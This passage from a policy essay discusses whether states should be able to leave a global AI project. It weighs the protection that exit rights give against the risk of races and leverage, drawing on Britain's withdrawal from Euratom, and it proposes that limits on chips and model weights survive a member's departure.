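States are more willing to join an agreement if they can leave it easily, because they will not want to be tied to rules about a technology whose risks and benefits they may judge quite differently in two years. Finke adds that members are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. Open withdrawal is at least visible to the other members, unlike secret cheating.

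The right to leave also protects members against the custodian. Under Forethought's plan, a country with 5% of the votes could do nothing about an ordinary decision that Washington had made alone. Finke warns that a global AI project could become powerful compared with any single member. Euratom could inspect and punish companies but could never have dominated its members, so Britain did not have to worry about what Euratom might do to it after it left. A member of an AI project might have that worry, and might want to leave while it still could.

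However, a custodian that members can leave easily may fail when it matters most. Scher and colleagues fear that if one country withdrew to build superintelligence, others would follow. Fear of a withdrawal could itself start a race, since each member would want to leave before the rest. A large member could also use the threat of leaving to get its way. In Forethought's plan, the United States would host half the computing power, so hinting that it might withdraw could give it more influence than its 52% of the votes.

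The weight each side deserves depends mainly on the custodian's purpose. If it exists to share costs and give mid-sized countries access to good models, as in the bridge-power partnership, an exit does limited harm and should be easy. But if it exists to prevent anyone from building something that could kill everybody, one exit can defeat that purpose. Supporters of this second kind of custodian have to accept that it will be difficult to leave, so they need much better safeguards against its abuse than Euratom had.

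Britain left Euratom's institutions completely, but suppliers' conditions still applied to the uranium, and Euratom kept some powers over plutonium that belonged to its members. This suggests a compromise for an AI treaty, though no source proposes it in these terms. A state could give up its vote, its payments and its share of future models at fairly short notice, while the limits on the chips and weights it had already received would continue to apply.

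Those surviving conditions work for uranium because Britain wants to keep trading and inspectors can still find the material. Both could be true of chips, given a good register and a few dependable suppliers. A surviving promise about model weights would achieve little without a physical barrier to copying, such as the divided encryption, and an enforcer that the departing state did not regard as an enemy. A kill switch that several neutral countries had to operate together would be harder to abuse than one held by a rival, but slower to use in an emergency.
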